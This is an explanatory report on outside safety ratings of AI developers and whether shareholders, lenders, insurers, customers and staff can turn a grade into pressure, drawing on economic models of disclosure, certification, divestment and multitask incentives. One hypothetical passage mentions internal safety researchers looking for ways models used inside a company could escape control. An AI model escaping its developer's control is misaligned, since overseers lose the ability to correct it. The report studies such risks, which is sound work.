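# Third-Party Ratings and Private Pressure on AI Developers' Safety Practices

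## Who rates AI developers, and who can act on a rating

Several kinds of organisation outside the AI industry publicly rate the companies that build advanced AI systems. For the July 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on how they assess the dangers of their systems, what they disclose and how they plan to keep control of more capable systems. The institute is a non-profit that has long argued for strong action against catastrophic risk from AI. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, came first with a C+, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. xAI in the United States, DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France failed.

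The institute cannot fine a company or stop it from training a model, and no law penalizes a company for receiving an F. Embarrassment alone might be enough to change a developer's behavior. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that its survey was already affecting discussions inside the companies, though he is not a neutral source. Otherwise, a grade affects a developer only if someone else acts on it, such as a fund that sells its shares, a customer that buys elsewhere, or an engineer who turns down a job. Whether such people do act, and whether developers then change what they do, are empirical questions. The answers may depend on who owns the developer, because some kinds of pressure work only on publicly traded companies.

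### The outside judges

A safety scorecard compares AI developers on their safety practices. The developers usually don't request it or pay for it. Its makers read what the companies have published, send them questions and grade the results. Five of the nine companies answered the institute's questionnaire in 2026. Axios reports that Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not, and that the reviewers graded them anyway.

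ESG raters score companies on environmental, social and governance matters, such as emissions, the treatment of staff and the make-up of the board. Some of these scores measure a company's effect on the world, but many measure how much environmental or social problems could reduce its profits. An investor who wants to know whether a developer's models endanger outsiders may learn little from scores of the second kind.

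A large fund owns shares in thousands of companies and cannot study every question on every ballot, so proxy advisers study the questions for it and recommend how to vote. The two largest are ISS and Glass Lewis. Proxy advisers make a separate recommendation on each question, so they can oppose one director while backing the rest of the board. They also advise on shareholder proposals, which are requests that a shareholder puts to a vote at the annual meeting and that usually do not bind the company.

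Credit rating agencies publish opinions of how likely a borrower is to repay its debt. A rating of BBB- or higher (Baa3 on Moody's scale) counts as investment grade, and many insurers and pension funds have rules against buying bonds rated below that. Credit ratings are unusually powerful because a small downgrade across this line stops these investors from buying, whatever they think of the company. Safety affects a credit rating only to the extent that an accident, a lawsuit or a ban might leave the borrower short of money.

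Certifiers check a company or a product against a written standard and issue a certificate if it passes. Auditors examine a company's records and report what they find. Most audits concern accounts, but an auditor could equally check whether a developer ran the tests that its safety framework promises. (A safety framework is a developer's own published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for, and what it will do when it finds them.)

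| Outside judge | What it judges | Who pays | Who reads the result | Does the company consent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety scorecard | Safety practices of AI developers | Usually donors | Press, officials, staff, the developers themselves | No, though it may answer a survey |
| ESG rater | Environmental, social and governance record or risks | Mainly investors | Fund managers | Usually not, though it may correct errors |
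| Proxy adviser | Questions on a listed company's ballot | Investors | Funds with votes to cast | No |
| Credit rating agency | Likelihood that a borrower repays | Usually the borrower | Lenders, insurers, pension funds | Usually |
| Certifier | Whether a company or product meets a standard | The company | Customers, insurers, regulators | Yes |
| Auditor | Accounts, or claims about conduct | The company | Shareholders and lenders for accounts; often only the board for other matters | Yes, by contract |

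Raters paid by the company they rate tend to get access to its records, but they depend on it for income and may hesitate to fail it. Credit agencies, certifiers and auditors all work under some form of this arrangement, known as issuer-pays. A scorecard's makers have no such conflict, but they see mostly what the developer chose to publish. A company that publishes little can therefore get a bad grade for its silence rather than its conduct, and outsiders can't easily tell which of the two explains the grade.

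Raters also differ in which companies they can assess. Proxy advisers have no advice to sell about a company without public shareholders, and ESG raters mostly cover listed companies because that is where their customers invest. Scorecards, certificates and audits can also cover private companies, and a private company that sells bonds may have a credit rating.

### The users of a rating

People who use a rating have leverage over a company when they can harm or benefit it. They can do this in two broad ways: exit (ceasing to deal with the company or selling its shares) and voice (voting, arguing or negotiating while staying).

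Shareholders can act on a rating by voting or by selling their shares. A share is a part of the ownership of a company, and it normally carries a claim on profits and a vote. Shareholders elect the board of directors, the small group that appoints and dismisses the chief executive and approves the largest decisions, but they do not vote on whether to release a model. Selling shares puts only indirect pressure on the company, because the money passes between the buyer and the seller. A sale affects the company only if the share price falls far enough that its next issue of shares raises less cash, or that the shares it gives its staff become less attractive.

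Votes also need not match ownership. Suppose a company has 1,000 shares. Its founder holds 100 with ten votes each, and the public holds 900 with one vote each. The founder owns a tenth of the company but casts 1,000 of the 1,900 votes, about 53%, which is enough to win any simple majority vote against all the other shareholders. Shares like the founder's are called supervoting shares, and big investors have long disliked them. A letter to SpaceX that the Maryland Comptroller (2026) published in June cites the principle of the Council of Institutional Investors, an American association of pension funds and other large shareholders, that each share should carry one vote so that the board answers to all the owners.

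Some shareholders cannot easily leave, either. An index fund buys every company on a given list, and its manager cannot drop one over a bad rating. Anthropic could soon join such indexes, according to The Korea Times' *What to know about Anthropic's massive IPO as it breaks records* (2026), and its share sale will probably affect Americans who never touch their retirement accounts. These savers can only try to influence the company as shareholders, and the fund manager usually does that for them.

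Lenders have no vote, but they can charge a company they consider risky more interest, attach conditions or refuse to lend. They include investors who buy bonds, which are tradable loans that pay interest and are repaid on a set date. How much lenders matter depends on how much the company borrows. The Korea Times puts Anthropic's debt at $6.2 billion, on which one extra percentage point of interest would cost $62 million a year. That would have little effect on a company whose revenue in the third quarter of 2026 alone was $16.96 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). But Anthropic has also committed itself to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, and had $132 billion of cash and short-term investments at the end of September. If it borrows to cover a good part of the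 difference, lenders will matter much more.

Business customers can refuse to buy or can write safety conditions into their contracts, as easily with a private company as with a listed one. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, said in November 2026 that corporate clients now supply most of the company's revenue, according to UA.News' *OpenAI may be ready for IPO in 2027, Brockman says*, which relays a Reuters report. That gives those clients leverage in principle. To use it for safety, they would have to ask about catastrophic risk, and a corporate buyer has more immediate reasons to ask about reliability and data protection.

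Insurers can raise a developer's premium, exclude harms caused by AI from a policy, or demand an audit before they offer cover. They have no such leverage over a developer that can afford to bear its own losses.

Employees are scarce in this industry, and a single resignation can draw public attention. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying publicly that AI developers were moving quickly and irresponsibly. The same week Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told *Fortune* that, given events in safety, it was "an ill-advised moment to go public". Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, links the remark to the alarm that followed Coxon's resignation, but also asks whether executives find distant catastrophe easier to discuss than present problems. Altman's account of his own motives is not strong evidence.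 If it is even partly true, though, one employee's resignation from a rival affected OpenAI's plans more than most ratings are likely to, and no rating played a visible part.

The public has the most diffuse leverage. People use the products and increasingly own shares in the developers. The Korea Times reports that Anthropic expected up to a fifth of the shares on offer in its sale to go to small investors. One person's decision to cancel a subscription or sell a few shares has almost no effect on a developer. A failing grade has no legal consequences by itself, but voters who read about one can press politicians to create them.

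### Listed and private developers

Anyone with the money can buy shares in a listed company and sell them at a published price. Listed companies in the United States must also file quarterly and annual financial reports, which Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX did not have to do as private firms, according to Texas Public Radio's *SpaceX blasts off with a record-breaking $75 billion IPO* (2026). These reports may reveal a lawsuit or a costly accident, but the filing requirement does not oblige a developer to publish its safety tests. A private company chooses its shareholders, negotiates what it will tell them and can often restrict whom they sell to.

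The nine developers in the July 2026 index stood as follows in December 2026.

| Developer | Listed or private | Owners and control |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Inside Alphabet, listed | Founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold most of the ten-vote shares |
| Meta | Listed | Mark Zuckerberg controls the vote through ten-vote shares |
| xAI | Inside SpaceX, listed since June 2026 | Elon Musk has about 82% of the votes |
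| Anthropic | Listed since 19 November 2026 | Seven co-founders have 50.1% of the votes; a trust elects four of seven directors |
| Alibaba Cloud | Inside Alibaba, listed | A partnership of senior managers nominates most directors |
| Z.ai | Listed in Hong Kong since 8 January 2026 | Backers include Alibaba, Tencent and local government funds |
| OpenAI | Private; share sale put off to 2027 at the earliest | A non-profit foundation appoints the board; Microsoft is a large investor |
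| Mistral | Private | Founders and outside investors |
| DeepSeek | Private; possible share sale in 2027 | Founder Liang Wenfeng owns 67.4% |

Six of the nine developers now belong to listed companies, up from five when the reviewers published their grades, because Anthropic joined the Nasdaq only in November (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The grades had no obvious relation to whether a developer was listed, though nine companies are far too few to settle the matter. Two of the three top-ranked developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, were private in July, and so were two of the three that failed.

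A listing may change less than one would expect because of who holds the votes, as the control column shows. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) warns buyers that Musk will be able to decide any matter that needs shareholder approval, and that holders of the ten-vote shares elect a majority of the board by themselves. At Anthropic, The Tech Portal notes, public shareholders can outvote neither the founders nor the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects the four directors. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a legal form for companies that pledge to balance shareholders' interests with the public good. On the day of the listing, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that the company would "not bend to either business or political pressure", as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reported. The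 share structure makes it easier for the company to keep that promise when investors want faster releases, but it equally protects the company from investors who have read a poor safety grade and want more caution.

Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, was the first large-language-model company in the world to list on a stock exchange, according to *China's AGI Pioneer and Leader Z.ai Listed on Hong Kong Stock Exchange* (2026), a press release from Qiming Venture Partners, one of its investors. It has since announced plans for a second listing in Shanghai, of between 2% and 8% of its share capital, as The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI plans to apply for Shanghai's Sci-Tech Board* reports. Its backers include local government funds and have helped it win contracts from state-owned enterprises, according to NDTV Profit's *China’s OpenAI Rival Zhipu Debuts In HK After $558 Million IPO*. Such owners and customers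 probably give more weight to Chinese policy than to a grade from a foreign non-profit.

DeepSeek shows how little say a private company's investors may have, even after investing heavily. The company recently raised roughly 100 billion yuan at an implied value of $86 billion, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek founder worth US$55 billion after latest fundraising* (2026). Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek千亿融资落地*, used the Chinese company registry to trace the new money to 31 backers, with the internet group Tencent and the battery maker CATL as joint largest. The registry lists none of them as a direct shareholder through this round. They hold their interests through a partnership managed by a firm that is 99% owned by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng.

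## Theory: how a rating gains power over a company

A rating usually makes a developer safer only through a chain of other events, and the chain can break at several points. Suppose an insurer reads a safety scorecard before it quotes a premium to an AI developer. Six things then have to go right:

1. The rating measures something real. If the graders saw only published policies, the grade may not reflect what the developer's staff do.
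2. Someone with leverage sees the rating and understands it. An underwriter may never have opened a safety scorecard.
3. That person changes a decision because of it. An underwriter who reads an F may still quote the usual premium, for fear that a rival insurer will take the business.
4. The new decision costs the developer something. A higher premium has no effect on a developer that can do without insurance.
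5. The cost reaches the people who decide on safety. A finance department can pay the premium without the head of research ever hearing why it went up.
6. Better practice is the cheapest response. A developer that can raise its grade by rewriting a policy document may leave its practice alone.

If each of the six conditions held 80% of the time, independently of the others, all six would hold together about a quarter of the time. But they aren't independent. When a lot of money depends on a rating, executives pay more attention to it and also have more reason to game it.

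Executives may also respond to a bad grade out of pride, even without pressure from an insurer or investor. The middle steps of the chain are then unnecessary, but the rating must still measure something real, and improving practice must still be easier than improving paperwork.

Economists have modelled most of these steps, usually with used cars, bonds or polluting factories in mind. Their results depend heavily on assumptions, some of which fit AI developers badly.

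### When silence counts as bad news

Scorecards depend on what developers disclose, so it matters whether developers have a reason to disclose anything. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued that companies will reveal their quality even when no law requires it.

In an invented example, five developers sell products that customers would value at $20, $40, $60, $80 and $100 a month if they knew how safe each one was. If no developer discloses its product's safety, customers will pay the average, $60, for any of the five. The developer with the $100 product can charge its full value by proving how safe it is, so it does. The average value of the other four products is $50, so the developer with the $80 product gains by disclosing too. The average then falls to $40, so the developer with the $60 product discloses, and then to $30, so the developer with the $40 product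 does the same. Only the worst developer has not disclosed, and customers can infer that its product is worth $20. Economists call this process unravelling.

The prediction that companies will voluntarily disclose their quality often fails in practice. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) reviews the theory, which assumes, among other things, that quality has a single dimension, that companies know their own quality, that disclosure costs nothing, and that customers will pay more for any improvement and draw the right conclusion when a company discloses nothing.

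The assumption that customers will pay for safety is probably the weakest one for catastrophic risk. A bank that licenses a model benefits when the model makes fewer mistakes, but it gains almost nothing from a lower chance that the model helps a stranger build a weapon, because the bank would bear only a tiny part of that harm. If customers won't pay for that kind of safety, a safe developer has no commercial reason to prove that it is safe.

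Costs also stop the process early. Suppose that proving one's quality costs $25 per customer in the example above. The developers worth $100 and $80 still disclose. The developer worth $60 would gain only $20 over the $40 that customers pay for a silent one, so it stays silent, as do the two worst. Customers then can't tell whether a silent developer is decent or bad. An AI developer might also stay silent to protect trade secrets, avoid legal exposure, or withhold details that would help an attacker.

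A developer may also not know how dangerous its own model is. Some companies are silent because they never ran the test, and a company with a bad result can stay silent and be mistaken for one of them. Requiring companies to publish all their findings doesn't fully solve this. Dranove and Jin cite work by Matthews and Postlewaite and by Shavell in which such a requirement leads companies to investigate less, as when a drug company does less research on side effects. A developer could likewise skip a test for dangerous capabilities if it would have to publish the result.

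Disclosure can also hurt a whole industry. Cigarette makers were reluctant to reveal the long-term harm of smoking, even if their own brands were less harmful, because the news would have reduced demand for all cigarettes. A relatively careful AI developer could face the same problem if its evidence alarmed customers about AI in general. But some developers talk openly about catastrophe, so this deterrent can't be very strong for all of them. A company may also worry that if it publishes good results this year, it will look bad if it stops next year.

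The July 2026 AI Safety Index only partly fits the theory. Three of the four developers that did not answer its questionnaire received failing grades, so the reviewers seem to have treated missing evidence much as Grossman and Milgrom expected customers to. But the developers stayed silent, which suggests either that they expected a bad grade to do them little harm or that honest answers would not have earned a better one.

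What buyers can infer from a missing certificate also depends on who orders the assessment. Stahl and Strausz (2017) point out that when the seller orders it, a missing certificate suggests that the seller has something to hide. Buyers can infer nothing about quality from a missing certificate if ordering the assessment was up to them. An investor can therefore infer little from the absence of a rating that the developer never had the option to request.

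### What a certifier chooses to reveal

Even a certifier that knows a company's exact quality may choose not to publish it. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) models a profit-maximizing monopoly certifier. In a class of such markets, the certifier does best by revealing only whether quality exceeds some minimal standard, and it can still keep a large part of the gains from trade.

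In an invented example, three developers have safety practices for which informed customers would pay an extra $0, $50 million and $100 million, respectively. Customers assume the worst of any developer without a certificate and pay it nothing extra. A certifier charges each developer the same fee. If it publishes exact scores, it earns $100 million whether it charges $50 million and sells to the better two developers or charges $100 million and sells only to the best.

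Now suppose the certifier gives all three developers an identical certificate. Customers will pay an extra $50 million for a certified developer, which is the average premium across the three. Each developer is willing to pay $50 million for the certificate, so the certifier earns $150 million. Customers have learned nothing about which developer is safer. No developer can gain by refusing the certificate, because customers would assume that it was the least safe of the three.

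The result depends on the flat fee. *On the (Ir)Relevance of Fee Structures in Certification* (Pollrich and Strausz, 2023) shows that a certifier allowed to charge more for better grades can publish everything and earn the same profit. In the example, it would charge $0, $50 million and $100 million, again $150 million in all. After the financial crisis of 2007–09, American reformers proposed flat, upfront fees for credit rating agencies because they suspected that fees tied to the outcome encouraged inflated grades. In this model, a flat-fee rule makes a profit-seeking certifier blur its grades. But the model assumes that the certifier follows its announced grading rule, so the inflation that worried the reformers can't happen in it.

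They also take the seller's quality as fixed, which is a serious limitation for anyone interested in safety, because a developer chooses how careful to be. In Albano and Lizzeri's model, as Dranove and Jin summarize it, sellers choose their quality, and those facing a monopoly certifier invest less in it than they would if all the information were freely available.

Competition between certifiers might help, since Lizzeri finds that it can lead to full disclosure. But a company that can choose among certifiers can also shop for the most favorable one. Suppose three unbiased raters assess a developer whose true score is 60 and, through ordinary error, arrive at 50, 60 and 70. If the developer publishes only the 70, the public sees an inflated score. A certifier's concern for its reputation doesn't reliably prevent inflated ratings either, since a reputation for leniency can bring in business.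 Dranove and Jin give the example of inspectors who pass cars that should fail an emissions test because drivers return to lenient inspectors.

Certifiers that don't seek profit may still prefer vague grades when participation is voluntary. Harbaugh and Rasmusen, in *Coarse Grades*, compare two American energy labels. The voluntary Energy Star label shows only that a product has met a standard, while the mandatory EnergyGuide label gives exact energy use and expected cost. A company that expects a mediocre score may refuse a detailed label but accept a simple pass. An AI safety certifier would have to choose between attracting more developers and revealing more about each one.

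Safety scorecards avoid much of this, since their makers don't need a developer's money or consent to publish an F.

### Selling shares or voting them

If a rating is accurate and investors believe it, they can respond to a bad one by selling the developer's shares, or by keeping them and voting for better practice. *Exit vs. Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2020) compares these options in a model of pollution, where every company can be clean or dirty and some investors care about society as well as their own wealth.

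Selling works poorly in the model because it lowers the share price, which attracts investors who don't care about pollution. If 10% of investors sell, fewer than 10% of companies become clean. Individual investors also have little reason to sell. When Broccardo and colleagues set the strength of people's social concern near the level observed in experiments, nobody divests unless the pollution is extremely harmful.

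Voting does better because a small shareholder bears almost none of the cost. Assume that a safety measure would cost a company $400 million and spare outsiders $1 billion of harm, a net gain to society of $600 million. A shareholder who values society's gains at a thousandth of her own puts $600,000 on the measure. If she owns one hundred-thousandth of the company, it costs her $4,000, and she votes for it. A founder with the same conscience and a tenth of the shares would lose $40 million, and he votes against it. (These figures are invented, but the comparison is the one in the model.)

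Broccardo and colleagues conclude that small, diversified shareholders have the best incentives on social questions and that large owners and managers with stock options are too reluctant to act. This is a problem at AI companies, where founders often hold both a large stake and most of the votes.

The argument holds only if shareholders vote as though their own vote will decide the outcome and know which option is better for society. The second condition may be fairly easy to meet for pollution but not for AI, since informed people disagree about whether a delay by one developer reduces risk or merely lets a less careful one go first. Broccardo and colleagues suggest that a "green" fund could study each question and vote as its investors would wish. Such a fund could use safety ratings, but errors in the ratings would carry over into its votes.

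Whether voting or selling works better also depends on how many investors are socially responsible. In the published version of *Exit versus Voice*, Broccardo, Hart and Zingales (2022) find that voting achieves the best outcome for society if most investors are even slightly socially responsible. If most are purely selfish, selling is more effective because a responsible minority can still sell when it would lose every vote, though neither strategy generally reaches the best outcome.

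### How much selling raises the cost of capital

Selling shares can hurt a company by raising its cost of capital, the return that investors require before they will fund it. A lower share price means a higher required return, so some projects that would have been profitable no longer are. Berk and van Binsbergen (2025), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, estimate that at current levels divestment raises the cost of capital of targeted companies by 0.44 basis points, or 0.0044 percentage points.

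They start from the capital asset pricing model, a standard theory in which investors want high returns and low risk and spread their money accordingly. One group then refuses to own "dirty" stocks, and everyone else has to hold more of them. Slides by Berk and van Binsbergen (2023) give an approximate formula for the extra return that the remaining investors demand:

**Rise in cost of capital ≈ MRP × V × γ/(1 − γ) × (1 − ρ²)**

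MRP is the market risk premium, the extra return investors expect from shares over safe assets, which Berk and van Binsbergen set at 6% a year. V is the dirty stocks' share of the whole market. γ (gamma) is the fraction of wealth whose owners refuse to hold dirty stocks, so γ/(1 − γ) is the ratio of the sellers' wealth to that of the investors who must buy the shares. ρ (rho) is the correlation between clean and dirty stocks. When ρ is close to 1, the two rise and fall together, so investors will swap clean stocks for dirty ones at a very small discount.

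| Assumptions | V | γ | ρ | Rise in cost of capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, using the FTSE4Good US index to define clean stocks | 27% | 2% | 0.93 | 0.44 basis points |
| Same index, highest industry estimates of socially conscious money | 27% | 33% | 0.93 | 10.6 basis points |
| Dirty stocks are those that no socially conscious fund holds | 18% | 2% | 0.80 | 0.79 basis points |

They estimate that socially conscious investors would need to own more than 80% of the market to have a significant effect. At 80%, the formula gives a rise of about 0.9 percentage points.

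One AI developer is a much smaller part of the market than the quarter considered above, which weakens the effect of a boycott, but its shares are probably more volatile and harder to replace, which strengthens it. The fuller version of the formula multiplies the result by the variance of the boycotted stocks divided by that of the market. Suppose a developer makes up 3% of the market, has a correlation of 0.6 with the rest and is twice as volatile, so that the variance ratio is four. Its cost of capital rises by about 0.9 basis points if investors with 2% of all wealth refuse to hold it, and by about 23 basis points if investors with a third of all wealth refuse. These inputs are invented, but they suggest that targeting a single developer would still have little effect unless very many investors joined.

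Berk and van Binsbergen also studied stocks entering or leaving the FTSE4Good index, which the largest social index fund tracks. Joining the index was associated with a one-off price rise of 0.24%, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Their direct estimates of the effect on returns are imprecise and change sign, so this test is better evidence against a large effect than against a modest one.

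Users can therefore respond strongly to a rating without doing much harm to the rated companies. After the research firm Morningstar began ranking funds on sustainability, $24 billion flowed into the highly ranked funds and $12 billion left the low-ranked ones, according to a 2019 study by Hartzmark and Sussman that Broccardo and colleagues cite. Those flows mattered a great deal to the fund managers, but whether they affected the companies in the funds depends on how readily other investors bought what the funds sold.

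### In defence of divestment

Defenders of divestment can dispute the calculation because it depends on other investors being willing to take the shares for almost no discount. Funds often have rules about what they may hold, and some investors react slowly or not at all to small price changes, so prices might have to fall further than the model implies. Economists still disagree about how much sustainable investing has changed the cost of capital, so 0.44 basis points is better read as one careful estimate than as a settled fact.

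They can also argue that selling shares was never meant to work through the share price. A public sale can shame a company, change what other people find acceptable and make a law more likely. Broccardo and colleagues accept much of this. They think selling is better than voting at changing people's preferences and at putting pressure on selfish people. But they add that a campaign's success may be unrelated to whether its goal is good for society. A frightening but mistaken rating could therefore drive a successful campaign.

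Another defence is that the threat of a sale makes managers take an investor's arguments more seriously. *The "Wall Street Walk" and Shareholder Activism: Exit as a Form of Voice* (Admati and Pfleiderer, 2009) makes this case. A chief executive whose pay depends on the share price has reason to listen to a large shareholder who may leave. The threat is stronger if other investors think the shareholder knows something about future profits, because they may then sell too. An investor who announces that she is selling on moral grounds does not give them this reason to sell.

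The most practical defence of selling is that voting is sometimes impossible. Broccardo and colleagues say this happens when one person holds most of the votes, as Mark Zuckerberg does at Meta, and when the company is private, like Koch Industries. Most of the developers in the July 2026 index fit one of these two cases. The theoretical case for voting over selling is strong, but it applies to few leading AI developers.

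An investor who refuses to buy newly issued shares withholds cash from the company itself. Berk and van Binsbergen doubt that even this achieves much when the project is profitable, because other investors will fund it. They prefer that socially conscious investors fund worthwhile projects that would not happen otherwise because they would lose money. For AI, that could mean paying for safety research with no commercial return. They also favour buying shares in order to vote them, which again requires shares that carry real votes.

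A higher cost of capital might not make a developer more careful. A company short of money may cut research that earns nothing, or release a product early to bring in revenue. Divestment aims to shrink dirty companies relative to clean ones, and among AI developers that helps only if the money and customers go to a safer one.

### What a better rating would have to be worth

A hypothetical example shows how much financial leverage lenders could have. A developer owes $40 billion, and its lenders offer to reduce its spread, the interest it pays above a safe benchmark rate, by 0.25 percentage points if it earns a good safety rating. The reduction would save the developer $100 million a year.

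To earn the rating, the developer must delay a model for more testing, which costs it $1 billion in lost profit. The spread would have to fall by 2.5 points for one year's savings to cover that loss. The rating lowers the spread by only 0.25 points, so the savings take ten years to cover the loss, ignoring that money later is worth less than money now. If keeping the rating requires a similar delay for every new model, the savings never cover the losses.

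The same $100 million would easily justify cheaper measures, such as an outside audit, a larger testing team or better security around a model, if those were enough to earn the rating. A rating backed by modest financial rewards is therefore likely to produce inexpensive improvements first and to have little effect on when a company releases a model, even though release decisions may matter most for catastrophic risk.

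The answer depends on how much the company owes. On $400 billion of debt, an interest rate lower by a quarter of a percentage point saves $1 billion a year, enough to cover the cost of the delay at once. Losing an investment-grade rating could also cost a company far more than a slightly higher interest rate. Both points matter only if lenders actually base their terms on safety, which has to be checked against what AI developers pay to borrow.

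For comparison, the baseline estimate for divestment, 0.44 basis points, comes to about $1.8 million a year on $40 billion of capital. Even the high estimate of 10.6 basis points comes to about $42 million.

### Effort moves to what the rating measures

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explain why stronger financial pressure can backfire as a remedy for weak ratings. They study an employer whose worker has several tasks, some easier to measure than others. Their best-known illustration is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Teachers might work harder, but they might also drop curiosity, creative thinking and written expression to teach what is on the test. They also mention a South Carolina teacher who was caught in 1989 giving pupils the answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating.

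In their model the worker divides effort among tasks, written as t = (t₁, …, tₙ). The employer sees only imperfect signals of that effort and pays a fixed wage β plus a reward α for each signal. The worker chooses the effort that maximizes

**αᵀμ(t) + β − C(t) − ½ r αᵀΣα**

The first two terms are expected pay, where μ(t) is the average signal that the effort produces. C(t) is the worker's cost of effort. The last term is the risk premium, which grows with the worker's dislike of risk, r, and with the random error in the signals, Σ.

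If the burden of work depends on a worker's total effort, more work on one task makes every other task more burdensome. A larger reward for a measured task then pulls effort away from unmeasured ones. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the harder it is to measure the other tasks, the weaker the reward for the measured task should be. In some cases the best contract is a fixed wage with no reward for performance.

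A developer under a safety rating is in a similar position. It might have 20 safety researchers, ten who write up test results for publication and ten who look for ways that models used inside the company could escape control. A scorecard gives credit for the published results but not for the internal work, which its raters can't see. If a better grade becomes worth $100 million, the company may move six people from the internal work to the published tests. That would raise its grade but might also increase the risk from its internal models.

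The company could instead hire six more people and leave the internal team alone, which is more likely if talent is available and the grade is worth more than the added salaries. The two kinds of work may also support each other, since a team that tests models thoroughly for publication may find problems that its colleagues would benefit from knowing about. Effort shifts most when the tasks compete for the same scarce people, as safety tasks at AI developers probably often do.

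The comparison with an employer is also imperfect, because an employer chooses both what to measure and how much to pay for it. With a safety scorecard, a non-profit chooses the measures, while investors, customers and insurers decide how much to reward a good grade. Nobody is responsible for matching the strength of the reward to the quality of the measurement, so a scorecard designed to start a public discussion could do harm if lenders tied billions of dollars in loans to its grades.

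One remedy Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest is for an employer to assign easily measured tasks and other tasks to different people, with strong rewards for the first group of workers and mostly fixed pay for the second. Similarly, a developer could set aside a budget for internal security that nobody can spend on improving its grades. Outsiders could make that commitment part of the rating, but they would need an auditor to check that the developer keeps it.

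### The case for governing AI through markets

In *AI Governance through Markets*, Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) argue that private pressure can have a large effect on AI developers. They propose four mechanisms. Insurers can charge more to insure risky systems, auditors can check developers' claims, large buyers can write safety standards into their contracts, and investors can examine a company's risks before funding it. All four need comparable information, so the paper's main practical proposal is standardized disclosure of matters such as adversarial testing, intended model behaviour and how much computing power goes to safety work. They do not claim that markets alone can protect society.

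Their central premise is that AI risk is also financial risk. They value an AI investment as its expected return minus a penalty for uncertainty, E(X) − λσ(X), where X is the return, σ(X) is how widely it varies, and λ is how much the investor dislikes that variation. A safety measure that makes returns more predictable can therefore be worth its cost.

Whether a safety measure pays for itself depends on the investor's aversion to risk, λ, as well as on the measure. Suppose a project has an expected return of $10 billion and a standard deviation of $4 billion (again invented figures). With λ at 0.5, the project is worth $8 billion to the investor, and a safety measure that costs $1 billion pays for itself if it brings the standard deviation below $2 billion. With λ at 0.1, the project is worth $9.6 billion without the measure and at most $9 billion with it, even if the measure removes all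 uncertainty. Tomei and colleagues acknowledge that λ is low when investors are excited about AI, which is when developers can raise money for the riskiest projects.

A larger difficulty is that E(X) covers only private returns. As Tomei and colleagues note, harm to outsiders does not count unless someone adds it to the calculation. Courts can add some of it by making a developer pay damages, but the paper describes AI liability law as unsettled. A company also can't pay out more than it has, so if an accident would bankrupt the developer anyway, its shareholders lose the same amount whether outsiders suffer $3 trillion of damage or $30 trillion.

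Insurance works best when losses are independent, so that premiums from many customers cover the few who have an accident. Losses from AI may not be independent, because many businesses use the same few underlying models and a single fault could produce claims from all of them at once. Tomei and colleagues suggest that catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose money if a specified disaster happens, could spread such losses among investors. But the buyers would need a way to price a kind of disaster that hasn't happened yet.

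Buyers may also have less reason to care about safety ratings than the paper suggests. It reports that some AI suppliers offer unlimited indemnities, promising to cover certain losses their customers suffer. Tomei and colleagues treat this as evidence that customers worry about risk. But an indemnity also moves the cost of those losses to the supplier. This is useful if the supplier controls the risk, though it leaves a fully indemnified customer with little reason to study a safety rating.

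The paper supports each mechanism with a case from another field, but the cases are less encouraging than they first appear. Owners of commercial buildings replaced roofs and made other improvements when insurers raised premiums, though insurers have long records of storm damage to work from. The video-call company Zoom hired outside security firms and strengthened its encryption after researchers and customers found weaknesses. Those weaknesses threatened Zoom's own customers, who could easily switch to a competitor. NASA imposed strict standards on Apollo programme suppliers, but it did so as a government agency spending public money, so that case is close to regulation.

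BP is the hardest case for the argument. The 2010 Deepwater Horizon spill cost the company $65 billion in clean-up and settlements, and its market value fell by $105 billion. Tomei and colleagues credit investors with forcing better disclosure and safety afterwards. Even if that is right, investors' due diligence had not prevented the spill, and lessons they learn after a disaster are of limited use if the disaster can't be reversed.

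Tomei and colleagues blame inconsistent ESG measures for greenwashing, in which companies look greener without polluting less, and they hope that standard disclosures will prevent similar "safety washing" in AI. Standards would make developers easier to compare, but would not by themselves stop developers from shifting their effort to whatever the standard counts. Some metrics that the paper describes as already standard, such as the computing power behind a model and its scores on knowledge and mathematics tests, measure size and ability rather than safety.

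Tomei and colleagues also estimate that if 1% of the money in large investment pools encouraged responsible AI, it could mobilize about $330 billion. By comparison, the foundation Open Philanthropy gave $46 million to AI safety in 2023. They concede that the two figures aren't comparable. Unlike a donor, a pension fund that prefers responsible developers still expects its money back with a profit.

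Their mechanisms look most promising for harms that fall on paying customers and happen often enough for an insurer to price. If an AI system leaks a bank's data, for example, the bank will notice, can sue and can change supplier. But if a model helps someone start an epidemic, most victims will never have had a contract with the developer, and an insurer will have no earlier claims from which to set a premium.

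## Experiments: what ratings did in other industries

Outside bodies rated funds, factories, restaurants and hospitals long before they rated AI developers, so economists have had time to measure the effects. Companies with good and bad ratings already differed before anyone rated them, so comparing the two groups doesn't show what the ratings changed. Many of the best studies instead use natural experiments, in which an outside event changes who gets a rating, or how visible it is, for reasons unrelated to the companies' conduct. Randomized trials are rare, though researchers ran one with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

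A study's choice of what to measure matters as much as its method, because a rating can move investors' money without changing the company, or raise a company's score without making anyone safer. Only a few studies tracked outcomes such as pollution, illness and death, and their results are the least settled.

### Savers and Morningstar's globes

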